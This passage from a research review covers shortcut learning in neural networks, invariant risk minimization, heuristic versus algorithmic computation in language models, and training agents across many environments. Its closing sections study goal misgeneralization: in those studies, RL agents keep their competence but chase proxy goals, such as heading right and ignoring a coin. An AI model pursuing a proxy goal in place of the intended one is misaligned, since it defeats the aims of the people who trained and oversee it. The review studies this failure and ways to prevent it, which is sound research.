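With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss is about 0.056 nats per example when α is 1%, and 0.325 when α is 10%. If the general rule makes no errors, it gives the shorter total once N · H(α) exceeds the extra length of its description. The table shows where the two totals are equal, using an invented figure of 1,000 nats for that extra length.

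| Share of counterexamples α | Loss per example H(α) | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 126,000 | 126 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 17,900 | 179 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 3,080 | 308 |

The number of counterexamples needed to remove a shortcut changes much less than the share needed. When counterexamples are rare, each one adds more to the loss, because the network becomes very confident in a shortcut that is nearly always right. By this calculation, the share needed depends on the size of the dataset, and even a tiny share is enough if the dataset is large.

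This differs from the break-even rule for flexible organisms, where the penalty for flexibility recurs in every generation. The penalty for description length counts only once, so enough data outweighs it. Weight decay of a fixed strength is more like the recurring penalty, because it adds the same amount to the average loss whatever the size of the dataset. If weight decay decided the outcome, the outcome would depend on α but not on N.

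The calculation also assumes that training finds the solution with the shortest total, but gradient starvation may keep a network using the shortcut long after the break-even point. It further assumes that the shortcut applies to every example and that the rule is never wrong. If labelling errors make the rule wrong on 5% of examples and the shortcut is wrong on 10%, switching saves only 0.127 nats per example instead of 0.325, so the break-even point rises from 3,080 examples to about 7,900.

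A network could instead keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. Listing the exceptions in an ideal code takes about N · H(α) nats and saves the same amount, so the break-even point doesn't change. But memorizing them may be easier for a real network than this code length suggests. Once the network has memorized the counterexamples, they no longer push it towards the rule.

### Testing the calculation on coloured digits

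Marty and colleagues tested their theory by training small networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digits were red or green, and in one experiment colour alone gave the right answer for 75% of the images. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

To predict where the switch would come, the researchers estimated description lengths from prequential codelength, which Ku and colleagues used to measure the difficulty of learning. The estimates included only the loss above the level the network eventually reached. Predicted and observed dataset sizes correlated at 0.976 across a range of settings. As expected, networks stopped using the colour cue sooner when it was less reliable. But they shifted gradually from one feature to the other, not suddenly as the theory predicts.

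More data can also make a network stop using the intended rule. In another experiment, red indicated a high digit in one environment and a low digit in the other, so colour alone did not predict the label. A pattern of pixels at the edge of each image identified the environment, and each environment had 50 such patterns. A network that memorized all 100 could combine them with colour to predict every label, whereas shape predicted only 85% of labels because some were randomly wrong. Networks relied on shape when trained on intermediate-sized datasets, but on the patterns and colour when trained on large ones. A network that relied on the patterns would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns.

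This experiment implies that a dataset favours the intended rule only if its size falls between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit exists only if some complex combination of cues predicts the training answers better than the intended rule does. The evidence comes from small networks on an artificial task, because estimating codelengths requires training a new network for every dataset size.

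### Easy rules and hard rules

Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples. Their networks classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was to check for the number 2. In the initial training data, a 2 appeared exactly when the intended rule held. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the 200,000 examples with sequences that contained a 2 but broke the rule. They measured each rule's difficulty by its codelength.

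| Intended rule | Codelength of the rule, bits | Codelength of the shortcut, bits |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 290 | 360 |
| The first two numbers match | 175,740 | 420 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 242,200 | 370 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397,640 | 370 |

For the easiest rule, 200 counterexample sequences, or 0.1% of the data, eliminated the errors. For the hardest rule, networks kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

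The break-even calculation gives roughly the same answer. Here the shortcut leaves the label uncertain only for sequences that contain a 2, so its loss is somewhat lower than N · H(α). With 200 counterexamples, the shortcut's total loss is about 2,100 bits, far more than the 290 bits for the easiest rule. With 50% counterexamples, it is about 138,000 bits, less than the codelength of any of the three harder rules. But the codelengths of the two hardest rules are too high, since guessing every label would take only 200,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting in the networks they used for the measurement.

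They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models that learned to recognize grammatical sentences. In one of 20 tasks, the verb had to agree with its subject, and the shortcut was that grammatical sentences began with certain words. The harder the rule was to extract compared with the shortcut, the more counterexamples the models needed for nearly perfect performance. The rank correlation between how easy the rule was to extract, relative to the shortcut, and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier than the shortcut, the models learned it without any counterexamples.

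Pretraining can therefore reduce the need for counterexamples by making the intended rule easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues didn't vary ease of extraction independently, so they didn't establish that it causes the difference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in language models trained by reinforcement learning.

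Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, did vary how easily a network can extract a feature (its availability) independently of how often the feature indicates the right answer (its predictivity). Each input contained an intended feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its signal by up to 64. They then compared each network with the statistically best classifier, which makes some use of both features.

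Networks could prefer the more available feature even when it predicted the answer correctly only 85% of the time. This bias grew with the number of layers, and linear models showed hardly any. In images where the colours of a circle and a square predicted the answer, a standard image classifier relied too much on whichever shape was larger. Classifiers trained on bird photographs became more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings when the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour.

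Predictivity and availability may not be fully separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the right answer increased. If so, counterexamples make a shortcut both less accurate and harder to extract.

### Model size and data in recent systems

Larger models are not reliably less prone to shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In the hardest test, the models had to distinguish urban from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could be misleading. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on the combination of car, background and object where it did worst.

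| Factor | Rank correlation with ordinary accuracy | With one shortcut | With two shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of worst-case accuracy. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on a standard image test scored anywhere from 31% to 86% on the worst combination of car and setting.

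Data selection also mattered. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 79% on the worst combination, compared with 54% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The two groups of models differed in other ways too, but smaller comparisons of otherwise matched models also favoured larger and better-filtered datasets. This may be because such datasets contain more counterexamples, though Sarridis and colleagues did not count them.

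Other recent papers also found that size alone doesn't solve the problem. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained language models on invented facts about people, with misleading correlations built into the data. Stronger correlations made the models worse at recalling facts and at indicating when they lacked an answer, and increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that newer and larger models, including Qwen3.5-9B, still make errors because they rely on an object's usual background.

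### More data with the same correlation

Geirhos and colleagues point out that enlarging a dataset doesn't remove its shortcuts if the larger dataset has the same biases. Without any counterexamples, α is zero in the break-even calculation, so N · H(α) is zero for any N.

Once a dataset has some counterexamples, adding ordinary examples helps a little to remove the shortcut. With 100 counterexamples, the shortcut's total loss is 325 nats in a dataset of 1,000 examples, 560 in one of 10,000 and 791 in one of 100,000. Adding counterexamples helps much more. If the smallest dataset grew to 10,000 examples and 10% were still counterexamples, the total would rise from 325 to 3,250 nats.

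Counterexamples matter as a share of the examples to which the shortcut applies, and those examples may be a tiny part of the dataset. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in the training data of Tülu 3, an open language model. About 250 of its 940,000 examples were questions about when someone invented something they had not invented, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The correct response was to reject the claim. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

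Hundreds of thousands of other examples did not prevent this shortcut, because they didn't contradict it. New versions of the model made fewer errors when the researchers either removed the false questions from the training data or added similar questions about true inventions. They also found signs of such shortcuts in commercial models. For instance, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers deliberately searched for failures, so their results don't show how often users would encounter them.

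In other cases, every training example carries the same unintended signal. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that if how a dataset was selected determines both the task and, say, the persona that answers, a model can't tell from that dataset alone which of the two it should learn.

Varied counterexamples can help with shortcuts that were not in training. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation in images, such as the link between umbrellas and rain, which misleads when someone holds an umbrella in sunshine. They drew the set from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so it is unusually difficult. All 15 models they tested scored 38% or lower on the original images, slightly below the 41% expected from guessing.

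The researchers then trained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 70% of the correlations and tested it on others. Training with one real image of each raised its accuracy from 35% to 46%. Training with ten artificial images of each raised it to 78%. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 14 points.

The model may have learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, as Yang and colleagues suggest. But if every training image is a counterexample, the model can also learn the new shortcut of rejecting the answer that the most prominent object suggests. That rule would work on the new correlations and fail on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right. Training must also include ordinary images to rule out this shortcut.

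A network may still represent a shortcut's feature even after training on a balanced dataset, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that the amount of word overlap between two sentences was still easy to extract from a model's internal representations after applying several methods meant to reduce reliance on it. Some such features are also necessary for the intended rule, so their presence doesn't prove that the network still uses the shortcut.

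### Learning what stays the same across environments

Instead of adding counterexamples, researchers can use the fact that a shortcut's reliability often varies between environments. Suppose colour gives the right answer 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training favours colour because it is right more often. But the right level of confidence in a prediction based on colour changes between environments, while for shape it stays the same.

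Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes use of this difference. A network first extracts features from the input, and a simple classifier then turns them into an answer. The method looks for features on which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. In practice, it minimizes the average, over all training environments, of

loss + penalty · (slope of the loss with respect to the classifier)²

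If the classifier is the best one for an environment, the slope of the loss in that environment is zero. Relying on colour would leave a nonzero slope in at least one of the two environments, so a large enough penalty on the slope leads the network to use shape.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assumed that the inputs are a linear mixture of features whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment and d features whose relation to it changes. They showed that invariant risk minimization then generally needs more than d environments, even with unlimited data from each. With d or fewer, some solution that uses the changing features satisfies the method's condition and has a lower loss than the intended solution.

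An example with two changing features, background and lighting, shows why. Each feature has a score, and both scores have the same random spread. The table gives each score's average for pictures of cows. For other pictures, the averages have the opposite sign.

| Environment | Background | Lighting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Background and lighting each vary in reliability between the first two environments, but their sum is equally reliable in both. A method that trains only on those two would use the sum as a stable feature and get most pictures wrong in the third. Training on all three environments rules out the sum and every other combination of background and lighting. In general, each new environment adds one condition that a misleading combination has to meet, so ruling out every misleading combination of a thousand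 changing features would require at least 1,001 environments. Alternating goals ruled out solutions in a similar way in the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues.

In nonlinear settings, even this number is not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that matches the intended one on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor in sufficiently different environments. The method penalizes this predictor so little that it would hardly distinguish it from the intended solution. If the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on almost every example. The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it.

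In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that even in very simple cases, the practical version of the method, which uses a linear classifier, can miss the stable relationship and do worse in new environments than ordinary training. It is also extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. The method requires someone to label the environment each example comes from, and it can't detect a shortcut that is perfectly reliable in every environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that, in the nonlinear case, the training environments must roughly cover the range of later ones for the method to work, and that ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well.

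## Does wider variation give one algorithm or more heuristics?

A large network might handle more varied training by adding a separate partial rule, or heuristic, for each new kind of case instead of learning a general algorithm. Each heuristic is right, or at least informative, for a limited range of inputs. A network with enough heuristics could do well on its whole training set and still fail on a case that none of them covers.

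Large models can memorize many special cases. For example, two whole numbers can be added in 500,500 ways to get less than 1,000, and a table of all the answers, at about 10 bits each, takes up 5 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, so the table would fill less than 0.02% of it. A lack of space therefore doesn't force such a model to learn addition instead of memorizing these sums.

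### Heuristics inside language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models released between 2021 and 2024 complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the correct answers for any one operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. The right answer gets the highest score because several neurons raise its score at once. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a known type of heuristic.

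When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems that heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. They also examined another model, Pythia-6.9B, at different stages of training. Heuristics already produced most of its correct answers at the earliest stage with good arithmetic, and the final set of heuristics formed gradually. The researchers found no sign of a general algorithm taking over later, the way one does in grokking.

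These models had to answer without writing out any steps, and they processed a number such as 226 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process each digit separately might work differently. A model that writes out its steps can also follow a general procedure in the text, even if it uses heuristics to compute each step.

More recently, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found heuristics in another task. It tested how well partial rules and the correct rule predict models' answers, including after changes to the models' internal states. According to the paper, these methods can't rule out exact computation, which may exist alongside heuristics in the same model.

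### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three didn't contain the distance between planet and sun. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

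Although the training data covered ten million solar systems, every planet moved in an ellipse because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. A network that continues the ellipse makes no mistakes on such data, so training contained no counterexamples to this geometric rule. The force test was also hard in one respect, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the network could infer little about that mass from the orbit, on which it has almost no effect.

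Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a network's design can determine which rule it learns from the same orbits. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, and never fully learned which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. The new networks received ordinary numbers, with random noise added during training. The table shows how well the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the networks' internal states, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

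| Positions the network could use | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with the longer view predicted later positions more accurately, so choosing the network with the lowest error would have selected the one that fits an ellipse. Fitting an ellipse is also a general algorithm for a single planet orbiting a single star, but it would fail on orbits that another planet disturbs, where Newton's law still holds.

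### When partial rules add up to a general one

As in grokking, the main reply to the objection is that a rule takes the same space no matter how many cases it covers. In the invented example below, a stored answer takes 10 bits, a heuristic takes 50 bits and covers 100 cases, and the general rule takes 10,000 bits.

| Cases in training | Stored answers, bits | Heuristics, bits | General rule, bits |
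|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | 5,000,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |

With heuristics available, the general rule still becomes the most compact solution, but at 20,000 cases instead of 1,000. However, this matters only if training favours compact solutions, and in large models that preference may be weak. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less. Language models also usually see each example about once, so a heuristic that covers 100 cases is more useful than a stored answer, which rarely applies again. This may be why Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics rather than stored answers.

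Partial rules can also combine into a general algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, each neuron in a network that has learned modular addition picks out a broad set of numbers that contains the answer. The network finds the answer where these sets overlap. The number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

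A similar method can identify any number from 0 to 104 by its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7. Individually, these remainders leave 35, 21 and 15 candidates, respectively, and combined they leave exactly one. Adding the remainder after division by 11 extends the method to 1,155 numbers, so one more partial rule multiplies the number of cases by 11.

The heuristics in Llama3-8B also work together to narrow down the answer, but less reliably. Some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they supported the correct answer less. Whether a collection of heuristics amounts to a general algorithm therefore depends on how completely and reliably they cover the possible inputs.

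### Telling a rule from many cases

Testing a network on inputs systematically extended beyond its training range, such as longer numbers or larger puzzles, can help distinguish a general algorithm from a collection of heuristics. Heuristics should fail where their coverage ends. But a general algorithm can also fail on longer problems, because small errors add up. If each step is right 99% of the time, only about 61% of 50-step problems come out right. A gradual decline with length is therefore weaker evidence of heuristics than a sudden failure at the edge of the training range.

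Researchers can also test for a shared algorithm by switching off parts of the network. Removing part of a shared algorithm should affect all inputs, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, while removing a heuristic should mainly affect the inputs it covers. In Llama3-8B, the damage was more limited to particular inputs. When heuristics overlap, removing one can have a smaller effect because the others still support the right answer.

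A third test measures how a network learns new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of a system, such as the position of pieces on a board. A network that had learned to track the state should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state. Networks trained on the board game Othello did poorly on this test, although about 90% of the moves they predicted were legal. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Their original training had not required them to tell such boards apart.

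### Game levels and a robot hand

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its own attempts. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) measured how many different levels a game-playing network needs to train on before it can play new ones. The benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple video games, each with a program that generates a practically endless supply of levels. The researchers trained networks on 100 to 100,000 levels, keeping the total amount of play the same.

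Networks trained on few game levels played those levels much better than new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the number of training levels passed a certain point, adding more also improved scores on the training levels, probably because what a network learned on one level helped it on others. Separate lookup tables for each level would not produce this effect.

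The order of the levels mattered too. In another experiment, the networks always played the same levels in the same order and had to start again after a mistake. They became competent at the first several levels but did very poorly when the order was random.

Results on Procgen are also evidence against the simplest form of the argument from capacity. Networks with up to four times as many channels per layer, and so roughly 16 times as many parameters, did better on new levels even though they had more room to memorize the 500 training levels.

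In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a network only in simulation, then used it to control a real robot hand. Because the simulator could not reproduce real conditions exactly, they varied the simulation's physical properties and appearance over a steadily growing range, a method they called automatic domain randomization. A standard program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the network only had to learn how to move the hand.

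The network had a memory, and the researchers found signs that it adapted to the hand it was controlling while its weights stayed fixed. This resembles in-context learning, because the network learns about current conditions from the movements of the hand and cube. Storing one set of movements for each simulation would have helped little, since the simulations kept changing. The result shows that varied training can produce a flexible skill, but not whether it also gives a system the intended goal.

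### More environments for language-model agents

Developers now train language models as agents, which use tools, websites or simulated worlds to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish between adding attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks in the same environment, and adding environments. An environment here is a set of rules for what the agent can do, what it observes and what happens next. A new shopping list for the same online shop is a new task, while a shop with different controls is a new environment. Zhang and colleagues argue that only new environments teach an agent to adapt to new rules, but their position paper doesn't test this.

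*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest experiment on the number of training environments. Each environment generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and makes them harder as the model improves. The researchers trained four small language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better when trained on more environments. Since even one environment supplies unlimited problems, the gain must have come from variety rather than the amount of data. But the same team wrote the training and test environments, so the test problems may resemble the training problems more than the problems a model meets in later use would.

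Two other experiments point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. In *EnvFactory* (2026), three models became better at using unfamiliar tools as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 to 85. The paper describes diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain was to be expected anyway. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. The two sets of problems differed in source as well as variety.

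Training on a single environment can make a model worse at others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each on one of four environments, and tested them on the rest. The environments were an online shop, household tasks, a science laboratory and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. When the model had first been trained on demonstrations, its success rate rose by 20 to 61 points in the training environment but fell in all 12 tests on the other environments.

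Training on Sokoban, the most abstract of the four environments, preserved the model's other skills better than training on realistic household tasks. The researchers suggest that an environment helps preserve these skills if it gives the agent a lot of information to process and requires long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, so the researchers tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read. This raised success outside the training environment in 11 of 15 comparisons and lowered it in three. It brought success above the level before reinforcement learning in only one case, so the added detail mostly reduced the loss of skill caused by training.

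Researchers can't easily say how many environments would be enough, partly because they lack good measures of how much environments differ. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that few papers study this and that nobody has yet established how performance scales with environments. These experiments also measured performance rather than the mechanisms inside the models, so better results in new environments could come from a more general algorithm or from more heuristics.

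### Does fine-tuning memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

The training method may matter as well as the variety of training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. Models trained by reinforcement learning could handle changed rules and unfamiliar images, while fine-tuned models tended to apply the rules from training. Reinforcement learning still required fine-tuning first, to make the models answer in a consistent format.

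*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this difference comes from training every example with the same instructions. The researchers fine-tuned models on Sokoban with the moves always named "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt told the models to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, they failed completely. In a "fake" version of the test, the prompt still asked for numbers but only the old words counted as correct, and the models did almost as well as in training. They could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instructions, which had never changed in training.

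The researchers then gave the moves new, random names in every training example. The table shows the results for a Qwen model.

| Training | Familiar test | Moves named 1 to 4 | Larger puzzle, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Answers only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Written reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
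| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varying the names solved the problem with names but didn't help with harder puzzles. The model learned a general procedure for the part of the task that varied, but the training puzzles always had one box on a small grid. The model did better on larger puzzles only when the examples also included written reasoning.

This last result doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, because the written reasoning came from another model trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. The result for the names is cleaner, since a search program supplied those answers. Lin and colleagues tested only two tasks and two base models. On one of the hardest tests, a card game with five cards, one of the models did better with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning.

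*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) attributes the gap to the loss function instead. If a model gives the next word of an example a probability p, the slope of the usual loss contains a factor of 1/p. This factor is 2 for a word with a probability of 50% and 100 for one with a probability of 1%, so fine-tuning heavily emphasizes the least likely words. Multiplying each word's loss by p removes the factor, which improved several models' results on mathematics problems. According to the paper, the change may not suit hard or unfamiliar material, where the right words also start with low probabilities.

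*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the generalization gap between the two methods in models that handle images and text. Fixed prompts, the loss function and the choice of examples could all contribute to the gap, and an experiment would have to vary them separately to measure each one's effect.

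## Can varied training make an agent pursue the intended goal?

Training an agent on many different levels can make it good at new ones without ensuring that it pursues the intended goal in them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay competent in new situations but behave as if they had a different goal from the one training rewarded. In this failure, called goal misgeneralization, the agent typically pursues a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

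Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct in every training situation, because more than one goal can earn that reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term only if the system could also achieve the intended goal in the new situation, for example after a little extra training. When they flipped one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization. They use "goal" to describe a system's behaviour, whether or not the system represents that goal internally.

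### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still went to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

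The training levels differed in layout and hazards, so the agents had to learn general skills. But the coin was at the end of every level, so none was a counterexample to the rule "go right". Langosco and colleagues list varied training among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, since agents trained with too little variety simply fail in new levels.

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in one test, their agent's average reward hardly changed.

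When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then collected coins throughout the level, including in places where it had never encountered one.

Small displacements worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the mouse found cheese elsewhere more often, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still brings the mouse near the cheese when the region is small.

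### Proxies that survive varied training

An agent's behaviour in training often fits several proxies for the intended goal. In CoinRun, the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The critic had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses the moves.

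A proxy can also be a useful step towards the intended goal. In another of their games, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though they needed only half of them.

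Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, except that the agents had received evidence against the proxy. The agents earned rewards for apples, lost points when monsters caught them, and could collect shields that destroyed monsters. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on games of that length learned to favour shields. In 200-step games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although apples had earned them rewards and shields never had. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

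An agent can also adapt to its surroundings while pursuing a proxy goal. Shah and colleagues report another experiment, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. During training, a partner sometimes showed it the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. When the researchers introduced a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

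In plasticity theory's terms, this agent was flexible, but the cue it followed was perfectly reliable in training and misleading in the test. The agent's developers suggest training with a wider range of partners, which would make the cue less reliable and encourage the agent to use its rewards.

### When training permits the proxy

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out how rare counterexamples can be before training permits an agent to follow the proxy. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose a substantial amount of the intended reward there. The share of such levels in training is α. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, so ε measures how imperfect the optimization is.

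Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) follows the proxy perfectly in every level and still comes within ε of the best average reward in training. Suppose α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. An agent that always follows the proxy gets a reward of 1 in 99% of levels and, at worst, 0 in the other 1%. Its average is then 0.99, which is 0.01 below the maximum, so training may stop there. If every later level is distinguishing, its average falls to 0.

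Raising α above ε rules out an agent that fails completely in every distinguishing level, but an agent can still fail completely in a share ε/α of them and stay within ε of the maximum. The table shows this share for ε = 0.02.

| Share of distinguishing levels α | Average loss from always following the proxy | Largest share of distinguishing levels in which the agent can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 100% |
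| 1% | 0.01 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4% |

The theorem shows that training allows such an agent, but not that training will produce one. The policy the agent learns also depends on which goal is easier to learn. Longer training can reduce ε, so a small share of distinguishing levels may eventually be enough. Similarly, in the break-even calculation for shortcuts, even rare counterexamples outweigh a shortcut if the dataset is large enough.

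### Training on the worst case

The second theorem concerns minimax regret training. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward it gets. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, while minimax regret training minimizes the agent's regret on the mixture where that regret is highest.

In the example, the agent that follows the proxy has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in distinguishing ones. Its average regret is only 0.01 on the original mixture but 1 on the worst mixture, which contains only distinguishing levels. A perfect agent would have no regret in any level. To come within 0.02 of that on the worst mixture, an agent must have a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, so it can't follow the proxy, whatever the value of α.

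The guarantee covers every later mixture of levels if those levels were available during training. It also assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. If part of a level is hidden, even the best agent may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

In practice, regret-based environment design uses a second program to search for levels with high regret while the agent trains on the levels that program finds. The program doesn't need any information about the proxy. If the agent runs to the corner and misses the cheese, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the program selects more of them.

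A search for high regret avoids unsolvable levels, which have a regret of 0 because no agent could do better in them. Searching for the lowest reward would favor these levels instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a low-reward search in a maze where walls sometimes cut the cheese off completely. With most training mixtures, about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

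### Three grid worlds

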